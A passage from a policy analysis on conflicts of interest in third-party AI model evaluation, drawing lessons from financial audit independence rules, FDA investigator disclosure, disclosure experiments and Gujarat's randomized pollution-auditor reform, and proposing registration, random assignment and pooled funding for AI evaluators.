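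Congress came close to abolishing the PCAOB, which inspects audit firms, in 2025, until the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the measure broke budget rules, according to The Trusted Professional. The board's chair was forced out that July. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025 and that its fines fell by half, to about $17.6 million. The SEC has since removed four of the five board members and appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chair, as Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* describes. The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, most of which comes from a fee on public companies and brokers (SEC (2026)). The board therefore does not depend on the firms it inspects for funding, but the officials who approve its budget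 and choose its members can still put pressure on it.

In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In September it voted to ease its quality control standard, and the amended standard takes effect on 15 December (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*).

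The independence rules may change. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, thinks the PCAOB does not need its own independence rules, and the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* schedules a proposal for early 2027. The SEC may then revisit its own rules, but it will not propose changes before 2027, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026). Hohl denies that he wants to weaken the rules. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that he is concerned partly because a large multinational can use only a few firms and may find that the rules disqualify all but one. AI providers could make the same complaint with more justification.

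### Whether the limits improve audits

Researchers have used the published fees to test whether consulting makes auditors lenient. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson examined about 3,000 American companies that disclosed their fees in 2001. Companies that bought relatively more consulting from their auditors showed more signs that managers had massaged profits, such as results that only just met analysts' forecasts, or unusually large accounting estimates that the company's business did not explain.

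Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam used a different measure the same year in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* They studied over 1,000 companies in financial trouble and asked whether the auditor had formally warned that the company might not survive. Giving a paying client such a warning takes courage, because it can scare off lenders. They found no link between non-audit fees and the likelihood of a warning. Their explanation was that auditors fear lawsuits and the loss of their reputation more than they value the fees.

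Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew re-examined the first study in 2003 and found that its results depended heavily on how the researchers had measured unusual estimates. After they adjusted for each company's financial performance, most of the link disappeared. In 2004, William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz tested whether companies that later had to correct their accounts had bought more of the services Congress banned. They found no consistent link between corrections and internal auditing or financial system design, and companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors had fewer corrections.

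None of these studies could assign fees at random, and companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ from others in ways that also affect their accounts. The studies may also disagree partly because leniency appears in some outcomes and not others. An auditor who fails to warn of a bankruptcy faces angry creditors within months, while one who accepts a generous estimate may never face any consequences. If so, an AI evaluator with a conflict is more likely to bias its choice of tests than to call a plainly dangerous model safe, and a study of final verdicts alone would miss the bias.

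Later work suggests that consulting can harm audits even when it does not make auditors eager to please their clients. Erik Beardsley, Andrew Imdieke and Thomas Omer reported in *The Distraction Effect of Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (2021) that audits were worse at offices that focused more on selling other services, even for clients that bought few of them. A cap on each client's fees would do little to prevent this. The effect of the European cap is hard to isolate because it was introduced with longer lists of banned services and rules requiring companies to rotate audit firms.

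The evidence on rotating audit partners is also mixed. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) studied the corrections that auditors in China made to draft accounts before publication. Partners made more corrections in their last year before compulsory rotation, presumably because they knew someone would soon read their files, and their successors made more in their first year. Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021) used PCAOB data on American audits and found little benefit from a new partner's fresh look, and no sign that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed.

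Replacing the whole firm is more disruptive. Italy had required it for decades, and Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues (2015) found that new auditors there worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year, yet audits were worse in the first three years than later. Rotating an AI evaluator's staff every few months while keeping the same firm would preserve more knowledge of the client.

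### Audits of large online platforms

The EU has already adapted the accountants' rules for audits of technology companies. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same company for more than 10 years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result.

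The promise not to sell related services in the following year is the most useful part for AI. Without it, an evaluator could find a weakness and then sell the remedy, which would give it a reason to find faults it knew how to fix and to stay on good terms with the customer. But the phrase "related to the matters under audit" still permits a lot of other work. EY did the first platform audits of both Google and Meta while also auditing their parent companies' accounts. This kept to the time limits because financial audits are a separate matter, but EY had other large fees to lose. Its work on the accounts did, however, already bind it to American independence rules, which restrict what else it can sell.

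Critics predicted problems well before the first audit reports appeared in late 2024. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Taming the Few* (2021) that auditors would be vulnerable to capture because they would have so few possible clients. Google, Meta and Microsoft owned nine of the first 19 services that the European Commission named as covered by these rules. Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann warned in 2024 that the big accounting firms might reduce ambitious technical audits to standard procedures and spread the work thinly across subcontractors.

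Some complaints about the first round of audits concerned problems that independence rules could not have prevented. The Commission's detailed rules require the platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and critics objected that auditors relied on those benchmarks instead of asking what the law required. In several reports, the auditor gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were the ones the public had most reason to ask about. Even an auditor with no ties to a platform would have needed some agreed way to decide whether, for instance, the platform had done enough to reduce risks to teenagers.

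### What AI evaluation lacks

Financial auditors can look up what correct accounts should contain and how to test them. An inspector can therefore review an audit years later and say that the auditor should have asked for more evidence. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in fields from finance to environmental protection and found that nearly all had specific standards and all gave auditors some way to get confidential information. AI evaluators have no agreed standard for how many times they must try to break a safeguard before calling it sound, and they usually have to negotiate for access.

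Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how far readers can trust an AI audit. They place the best current practice at the first level. An audit at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third or fourth level. Until evaluators agree on methods, a lenient evaluator can defend almost any choice as a reasonable difference of opinion, and an inspector would have little basis for objecting.

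The accounting limits also depend on firms having many clients. Each of the largest accounting firms audits hundreds of public companies, so dropping one rarely threatens the business, even if it hurts the local partner's results that year. An evaluator of the most capable AI models has perhaps half a dozen potential clients. Requiring AI companies to change evaluators every 10 years would achieve little if the same few evaluators traded clients, though new staff might still help.

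Unlike AI evaluators, accountants need a licence, and the PCAOB can bar a firm or an individual from auditing public companies. Brundage and colleagues want the field to set up its own accreditation scheme, along with a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could withdraw accreditation. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that such a body would need protection from the industry's allies in government as well as from the evaluators it inspected.

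Lawsuits can also ruin auditors. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the auditor if the audited accounts were materially wrong, and the auditor then has to prove that it investigated properly. Someone harmed by an AI model would find it much harder to show that an evaluator owed them a legal duty. Brundage and colleagues also worry about the opposite danger, that legal threats will deter honest testers, and want to protect those who follow good practice. Both concerns are reasonable, but the studies that found that consulting fees did not sway auditors attributed this to fear of lawsuits and lost reputation. Most AI evaluators have only their reputation at stake, so those results are weak grounds for letting an evaluator advise the company it tests.

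## Conflict rules in clinical trials

A listed company pays an outside firm to audit it. Drug companies are more involved in producing the evidence about their own products. They commonly plan the trials, pay the doctors who run them and help to write up the results. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, cites estimates that industry funds about 70% of trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. Of these, 329 had at least one author who worked in industry, and in 123 only industry analysts handled the data.

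Few organizations other than a product's manufacturer could pay for its clinical trials, so regulators let manufacturers fund them and try to limit the bias. Investigators must disclose their financial interests, and other safeguards limit what a biased investigator could do even if nobody knew about the interest.

### What American investigators disclose

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (1998), usually called Part 54, requires the company to report the financial interests of its investigators, the doctors and researchers who treat or assess the patients. The rule covers trials that the company relies on to show that the drug works, and trials in which a single investigator supplies much of the safety evidence.

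| Interest | When the company must disclose it | Equivalent in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay that could depend on the result | Always | A bonus for Larkfield if Orrin's model passes |
| A stake in the product, such as a patent | Always | A licence fee for a filter built into the model |
| Shares in the trial's sponsor | Always if the company is private; above $50,000 if it is listed | A tester's shares in Orrin |
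| Other payments from the sponsor | Above $25,000, leaving out the cost of running trials | Consulting fees, or free credits for Larkfield's own research |

The dollar limits cover the trial and the year after it, so a company cannot avoid them by waiting six months to reward a helpful investigator with a consulting contract. The interests of spouses and dependent children count too. The Gray Sheet's *Clinical investigator financial disclosure final rule sets $25,000 payment, $50,000 equity threshold* notes that the FDA had proposed a $5,000 limit in 1994. The final figures have not changed since 1998, and inflation has roughly halved their value, so the rule now covers smaller interests in real terms.

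The exception for the cost of running trials would be a poor basis for AI rules. It covers other trials as well as the one under review, so a rule copied from it could leave out most of the €3 million a year that Larkfield earns from red-teaming for Orrin.

For each investigator, the company files either Form 3454, to certify that the investigator has none of these interests, or Form 3455, to disclose an interest and any steps the company took to limit bias. A company that tried and failed to get the information may say so and explain why. The FDA can refuse to consider an application that has neither form nor such an explanation.

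Part 54 does not disqualify investigators who have financial interests. The FDA weighs the size and nature of the interest against the design of the trial. The design may offer enough protection if most investigators have no interest, if someone other than the conflicted investigator measures the outcomes, or if the trial is blinded, meaning that doctors and patients do not know who is getting the drug. If the FDA still has serious doubts, it can audit the investigator's data, ask for more analysis or another independent study, or refuse to rely on the trial. The FDA can also check the results to see whether a conflicted investigator's patients did suspiciously well, whereas an EU buyer has to judge Larkfield's independence before any testing starts.

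### The inspector general's report

The FDA can use these powers only if it receives accurate disclosures and reads them. *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Investigators' Financial Information* (2009), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, examined all 118 marketing applications that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2007. Of the 29,691 investigators listed, 206 (0.7%) disclosed a financial interest. Most of these interests were consulting fees and other payments, with a median of $47,252 where the company gave a figure.

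The inspector general contrasted this share with earlier research, which had found industry ties among 23% to 28% of academic researchers. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* found such ties among 58% of the lead investigators in a sample of drug trials published in 2013. Neither comparison proves that investigators hid ties, because many of them are ordinary practising doctors and smaller ties fall below the limits in Part 54.

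The FDA could supply a complete list of investigators for only 7% of the applications, so it usually could not tell whether a company had left someone out. Companies said they could not get information from 1,123 investigators, more than five times the number who disclosed an interest. For 31% of applications, the FDA's reviewers left no record of having looked at financial information. Inspectors did not routinely check it either. An inspection that reviewers requested in 2006 found five investigators whose interests the company had not disclosed.

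Reviewers in the FDA's drug centre, whose template included a question about financial interests, recorded a review of those interests for 95% of applications. Reviewers in the device centre, who had no template, did so for 28%.

The FDA took action on six of the 49 applications with a disclosed interest, and each time it decided that the data were sound. On ten others, neither the company nor the FDA recorded doing anything about the interest, and reviewers did not record their reasons, though they may have had good ones.

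Timing was the other weakness. Companies must collect the information before an investigator joins a trial, but they send it to the FDA only with the marketing application, after the trial has ended. By then the FDA can reanalyse the data but cannot ask for a different investigator. The inspector general recommended that companies submit the information as each investigator starts work.

The FDA accepted the other recommendations but rejected this one. It said that collecting the information early was the companies' responsibility, that reviewing it early would take a lot of work, and that many trials never lead to an application. It also thought good trial design mattered more, since money is only one source of bias. The inspector general answered that companies were already supposed to have the information and already sent the FDA the names of new investigators. Trials that never lead to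 an application also put patients at risk.

The FDA then issued a directive in 2009, and draft guidance and a compliance guide for its staff in 2011, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The HHS Office of Inspector General pressed for earlier submission again in January 2013, as FDAnews' *OIG Urges FDA to Strengthen Investigator Financial Oversight* (2013) reported. The office still lists the recommendation as unimplemented on a web page that was due for an update in July 2025. Applicants still submit the forms with the marketing application, according to the FDA (2025).

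The FDA's objection about workload is somewhat persuasive when an average application involves about 250 investigators, but it would be weak in AI testing, where a regulator might have a dozen people to check. Evaluators that publish an AEF-1 checklist only with the finished report repeat the FDA's mistake, because by then it is too late for outsiders to ask for a different tester.

### Whether sponsorship changes results

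Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harms, and the confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show whether sponsored studies differed from others.

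Sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual measures of quality and were more often properly blinded, but their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. A reviewer who checked only the methods would have missed this problem, and an inspector who checks only whether an AI evaluator followed good procedure could miss a similar one.

These ratios cannot show that sponsorship caused the difference, because companies may choose to fund trials of drugs they already expect to succeed, or pick a weak competitor for comparison. Oostrom addressed this by comparing trials that tested the same set of drugs under different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared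 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

Most of this gap came from selective publication. Manufacturers' trials were more likely to be published when their drug did well, and the gap shrank when Oostrom included unpublished trials. Trials with different funders were similar in length, dosage and the patients they enrolled, although sponsors may have differed in ways that the data did not capture. The bias could therefore arise even if every investigator was honest. AI companies could bias the published record in a similar way if they can block publication of an evaluation or, as in METR's pilot in early 2026, withdraw from it silently.

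### Registration, monitoring and ethics review

Trial registration makes it harder to hide results. Before enrolling patients, researchers enter the trial's design and main outcome in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov. Leading medical journals have required this since 2005. Outsiders can see when researchers never report a trial's results or report a different outcome from the one they registered.

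Oostrom found that the effect of sponsorship was smaller after 2005, and smaller for registered trials than for others. Other reforms happened at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, studied drug trials reported to ClinicalTrials.gov before the drugs were approved. Among trials not registered in advance, the number of results jumped just past the 5% threshold for statistical significance. Chance alone would not produce such a jump, so some researchers had probably reported selectively or adjusted their analysis until the result was significant.

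Large blinded trials often have an independent data monitoring committee too. Its members review the results as they come in, which the company's own team normally cannot do, and can recommend stopping the trial if patients are being harmed. Although the company usually appoints and pays the members, the FDA gives these committees some weight. One reviewer judged an investigator's fees of more than $25,000 acceptable partly because the trial had independent monitoring, blinding and many other investigators.

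An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must approve a trial before it starts. The board's job is to protect patients, but as of a 2009 inspector general's report, it did not have to consider investigators' finances. The health department strongly urged boards to do so, but by one estimate only a quarter routinely did.

Medical journals ask authors to declare their interests when they submit a paper. Many use a standard form that covers the previous three years. Editors seldom have time to check these disclosures, and readers see them even later than the FDA receives its forms.

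### Whether disclosure improves advice

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that disclosure, which is supposed to let people correct for an adviser's bias, can make that bias worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details of the experiment behind the claim.

The researchers recruited 147 students and asked some to estimate the value of the coins in six jars, each holding between $10 and $30. These estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Other students, the advisers, examined the jars closely, knew the range of values and wrote suggestions for the estimators. All estimators earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while two groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators learned of this conflict in only one of those two groups, from a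 note in large type under the advice.

| Average per jar (true average value $18.16) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

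Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Cain suggests that they may have felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning, or that they may have expected estimators to discount the advice and raised it to compensate. Estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but it had gone up by $4.

Each group had only about 20 to 27 people, and the fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them closer to the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people, used house prices to address this and paired each adviser with the same estimator for four rounds. The houses had sold for $175,000 to about $200,000. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those who had to disclose theirs suggested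 $255,394. When Sunita Sah later repeated the house-price study, disclosure again made the advice more biased, but she found little or no evidence that it affected the people receiving the advice.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three in which disclosure reduced bias. It did so when advisers could build a reputation and estimators got feedback, when estimators could punish bad advice, and when advisers were reminded of a professional duty to put clients first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. In the experiment with punishments, an adviser who gave bad advice was certain to pay a penalty if the estimator asked for one. Outside the laboratory, most biased advice is defensible and the adviser often believes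 it. Cain and Banker have a stake in this argument, since Cain ran the original experiments, but their point about deniability is a good one.

Larkfield's report on Orrin was deniable in this way, because every choice had a reasonable explanation. A note in the report saying that Orrin was a major client might therefore do little to restrain Larkfield, and could make its staff feel that they had done their duty. But a regulator has more options than a student in the jar experiments. It can ask for the transcripts, take Larkfield off the Orrin tests or hire a second evaluator. The experiments are stronger evidence against relying on published disclosures alone than against the declarations that EU bidders have to sign, because the buyer can act on those before testing begins.

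Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments showing that disclosure could lower trust in the advice while making people feel more obliged to follow it. According to Cain and Banker, people worry that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation, and they comply less if they can turn it down privately. An official who will meet Larkfield's team again might feel the same pressure, so someone who does not work with the evaluator should judge its declaration.

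### Checking declarations against payment records

Since 2013, American makers of drugs and devices have had to report even small payments to doctors, and the government publishes the records online. In 2018, Cole Wayant and colleagues compared these records with the journal disclosures of American cancer specialists who had written up trials of newly approved drugs. They found that about a third had not fully disclosed payments from the trial's sponsor. That September, José Baselga resigned as chief medical officer of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York after *The New York Times* and ProPublica reported that he had not disclosed millions of dollars in industry payments in dozens of articles.

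A mismatch does not always mean that someone hid a payment, because the records contain mistakes and an author may honestly think that a fee for an unrelated drug is irrelevant. But the comparison works because the information comes from the payer, which has its own accounts and can be fined for omissions. Nothing similar exists for AI. If AI providers had to publish what they gave each evaluator, in money and credits, a regulator could check Larkfield's declaration in minutes.

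### What AI evaluation could borrow

| Safeguard in clinical trials | Closest thing in AI evaluation | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure forms | AEF-1 checklists; declarations to the Commission | Few outside checks |
| Public payment records | None | Providers do not have to report what they pay evaluators |
| Advance registration | Individual evaluators can publish a plan | No shared register that evaluators have to use |
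| Blinding | Graders can score answers without knowing whose model wrote them | Testers usually know whose model they are attacking |
| Monitoring committee | Evaluators working inside companies | They have no settled right to recommend a halt |
| Ethics review | Covers studies with human volunteers | Most model tests have none |

Advance registration looks like the easiest rule to copy. Larkfield could have filed a plan stating which versions of Orrin's model it would test, how many attempts it would make, what would count as getting past the safeguards and when it would publish. It would then have had to explain why it left out the version for software developers. If the plan had made the number of successes the main result, Larkfield could not have reported its nine successes in 50 attempts only in an annex.

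Larkfield could not publish the plan at the start, because Orrin might then fix only the weaknesses that Larkfield was going to look for. Larkfield could deposit the plan with the AI Office and release it with the report. It could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the plan that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. Red-teamers need to improvise, so the plan should set the effort and the measure of success without listing every attack. They can report unexpected findings separately, as trial researchers do with unplanned analyses.

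Registration would also expose missing evaluations if the register recorded each evaluation when it began. If Orrin pulled out halfway, the entry would remain. AI companies might then agree to fewer voluntary evaluations, so the rule would work best where the law or the Code of Practice already requires them.

Other protections depend on having many investigators, which AI evaluation does not. In a trial with hundreds of investigators, the FDA can compare the results of those who have a financial interest with everyone else's, or ask for an analysis that excludes them. If Larkfield is the only firm testing Orrin's model, there are no other results to compare or analyze. Paying a second evaluator to repeat some of the tests is the nearest substitute.

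The FDA can also keep a new drug off the market until the agency is satisfied, so the drug company has a strong reason to pay for another trial if the FDA distrusts the one it submitted. AI providers do not need the AI Office's approval before they release a model. Orrin's model could already have millions of users by the time the Office had decided that Larkfield's report was unreliable and arranged another evaluation.

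## Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator

Larkfield could declare every euro it receives from Orrin and still risk losing €3 million a year by publishing a harsh report. Critics of declarations argue that disclosure reveals this incentive without removing it. They want someone other than the AI provider to choose the evaluator, pay it, or both.

The criticism has less force when a regulator hires Larkfield, because the regulator can act on what it learns. When Orrin hires Larkfield, as it would under the EU's Code of Practice, the declaration goes first to a buyer that benefits from the conflict. Raji and colleagues collected evidence on such arrangements from other industries. For example, drivers whose cars fail an emissions test are less likely to return to the same testing station, which gives stations a reason to pass dirty cars. Raji and colleagues concluded that companies should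 ideally neither select nor directly pay their own auditors.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best test of this idea is a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire and pay a certified auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent the regulator a yearly report. Under the state's existing conflict rules, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480)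 for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. They randomly assigned each of the 233 an auditor, and a central fund paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

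Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of the plants that still chose their own auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Assigned auditor, central fund |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
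| Repeat checks that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The "just under" range runs from 75% to 100% of the limit. Auditors had apparently been inventing figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors. Some researchers, including George Loewenstein, had argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial even if they want to. In Gujarat, at least, most of the false reporting disappeared when the incentives changed.

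About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average levels were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The drop came mainly from water pollutants and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few plants in the comparison group with extreme readings, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the average reduction at 28%.

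The dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest report. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% for plants slightly over the limit. Honest evaluation of AI models might similarly do little to change providers' behavior unless a regulator is prepared to act on bad results.

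### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still file a false report. Repeat checks would give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately if plants could keep hiring the most lenient one. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

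Two findings give some indication of the separate effects. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began in the second year, after allowing for the existing trend. Auditors whose work had recently been checked also became more accurate at plants outside the new system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too. Neither finding comes from random assignment, so other changes at the time could explain them.

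Anyone adapting the reform to AI should therefore be wary of adopting only its cheapest part. If a provider paid into a fund but chose the evaluator, the evaluator would still want to be rehired. If a regulator chose the evaluator but nobody repeated the evaluator's tests, the evaluator could do as little work as possible for a guaranteed fee.

The comparison with AI has other limits. A pollutant reading has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a second reading can expose an invented one. It is harder to show that an AI evaluator chose an easy scope or stopped testing early. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation may give auditors a stronger reason to be honest in concentrated markets. The few firms that test advanced AI models are better known than Gujarat's auditors, so false reporting on Gujarat's scale would be surprising among them. The reform might therefore have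 a smaller effect on AI evaluation than it had in Gujarat.

In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator's officials decide who audits which plant, and the plants pay a fixed cost. J-PAL's account includes no results for the statewide scheme. The blogger gulzar05 (2017) argued that rechecking auditors' work took too much effort for weak public systems to do at scale, and that a trial of single audits would have been more useful. The reform also had unusual support. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, credits a history of court supervision, citizen activism, and agreement among industry and auditors that the old system was not working. AI companies have not generally agreed that they should stop choosing their evaluators.

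### Proposals for AI

Several groups of researchers have proposed parts of a similar system for AI:

| Change | How it would work | Who proposes it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside selection | A regulator or accreditation body picks the firm that tests Orrin's model | Raji and colleagues |
| Pooled payment | Providers pay into a fund, which pays the evaluator | Raji and colleagues; Brundage and colleagues, as one option |
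| Random assignment | A draw among qualified firms with no ties to Orrin | None of these groups |
| Repeat testing | A second team with the same access redoes some of the work | Brundage and colleagues, as a way to inspect auditors |
| Oversight board | A board sets independence rules and punishes firms that break them | Both |
| Public registers | Evaluators list their affiliations and financial stakes; a database holds summaries of results | Brundage and colleagues for interests; Raji and colleagues for results |
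| Guaranteed access | Evaluators get direct access to models on written terms that last several years | Adan and colleagues, for joint testing and access programmes |

The changes could work together as follows. Three months before Orrin expects to finish a model, it notifies the AI Office. The Office consults the register of interests and removes Larkfield and any other firm with recent ties to Orrin from the list of accredited evaluators. Software picks one of the remaining firms at random. The fund pays a fee that the Office set in advance, regardless of the findings. The evaluator sends its report to Orrin and the Office on the same day, and Orrin can correct errors and request redactions but cannot block the report. A second team repeats one in five evaluations, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. Finally, the Office adds a summary to the public database.

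The European Commission can already appoint experts to evaluate a particular model. Replacing the evaluators that providers hire under the Code would require changing the Code or the law. Under the AI Office's scoring proposal, the provider would still choose and pay the evaluator.

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one way of paying evaluators, because there is little evidence on which works best, but they wanted to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Besides a levy and a pool run by a regulator, they suggest that insurers or large business customers in regulated sectors could pay. An insurer that covers Orrin's liabilities would lose money if a lenient evaluator understated the risk, so it has reason to hire a strict one. But Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for the ordinary risks of using AI systems, not for the more uncertain risks of developing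 the most advanced models. An insurer would have little reason to pay for biological weapons tests if its policy excluded disasters caused by those weapons.

A levy could be small. Suppose providers release 12 major models a year and evaluators test each for four kinds of risk, at €400,000 per test. The tests would cost €19.2 million, and repeating a fifth of them would bring the total to about €23 million. If the providers' combined revenue were €60 billion, a levy of 0.04% would cover that total. The fund should charge by revenue or by the number of models released, and never by the test results, because providers would then gain again from lenient evaluators.

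### Accreditation and oversight boards

An outside party that selects evaluators needs a list of firms to choose from. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic accreditation in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with additional endorsements in subjects such as hacking or biological risk. People without accreditation could still do narrow technical tasks. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to a government licence, because studies of other occupations suggest that licensing reduces the number of people offering a service and has mixed effects on quality.

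Raji and colleagues would place the oversight board inside a public agency or set it up as a separate public interest institution. The board could ban evaluators from selling other services to the companies they audit, discipline those that break the standards, and decide whether evaluators must rotate between clients. Random assignment needs the ban on other services. If Larkfield were randomly assigned to test Orrin's model, it could still go easy on Orrin in the hope of selling it something else.

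Brundage and colleagues suggest testing evaluators by having a separate auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access. Some differences between the two audits would not come from a conflict of interest. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. An AI oversight board should therefore measure how much evaluators without conflicts of interest disagree before it treats a difference as a sign of leniency.

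### Money without access

Evaluators paid from a fund would still depend on AI providers for access to models. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over an evaluation's design, such as its tasks and scoring, from authority over what it runs on, including computing power, data, funding and access to models. In the 12 African evaluation projects they examined, no team that controlled only the design had more than partial independence. The sample is small, and they acknowledge that the result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat the tests. Their distinction is still useful because a levy would end only the provider's control over funding.

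The money would therefore have to come with guaranteed access. Adan and colleagues want evaluators to have renewable, multi-year direct access to models, including their internal workings where the evaluation requires it. They also want participants in joint tests to be able to publish separately and keep using the tools they helped build. For assigned evaluators, a law could set a deadline for Orrin to provide access and let an arbitrator settle disputes. It could also ban Orrin from keeping the test questions or training on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to do either.

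### Government institutes as evaluators

Public institutes already test AI models without charging the providers. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had far less. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, lists independence, information security and access to classified material as the advantages of having such institutes develop tests. These make them well suited to testing for risks from biological or nuclear weapons. But having institutes develop the tests is expensive and does little to help private evaluators grow. An institute can instead develop tests jointly with contractors, or give grants to outside groups and accept less control over quality.

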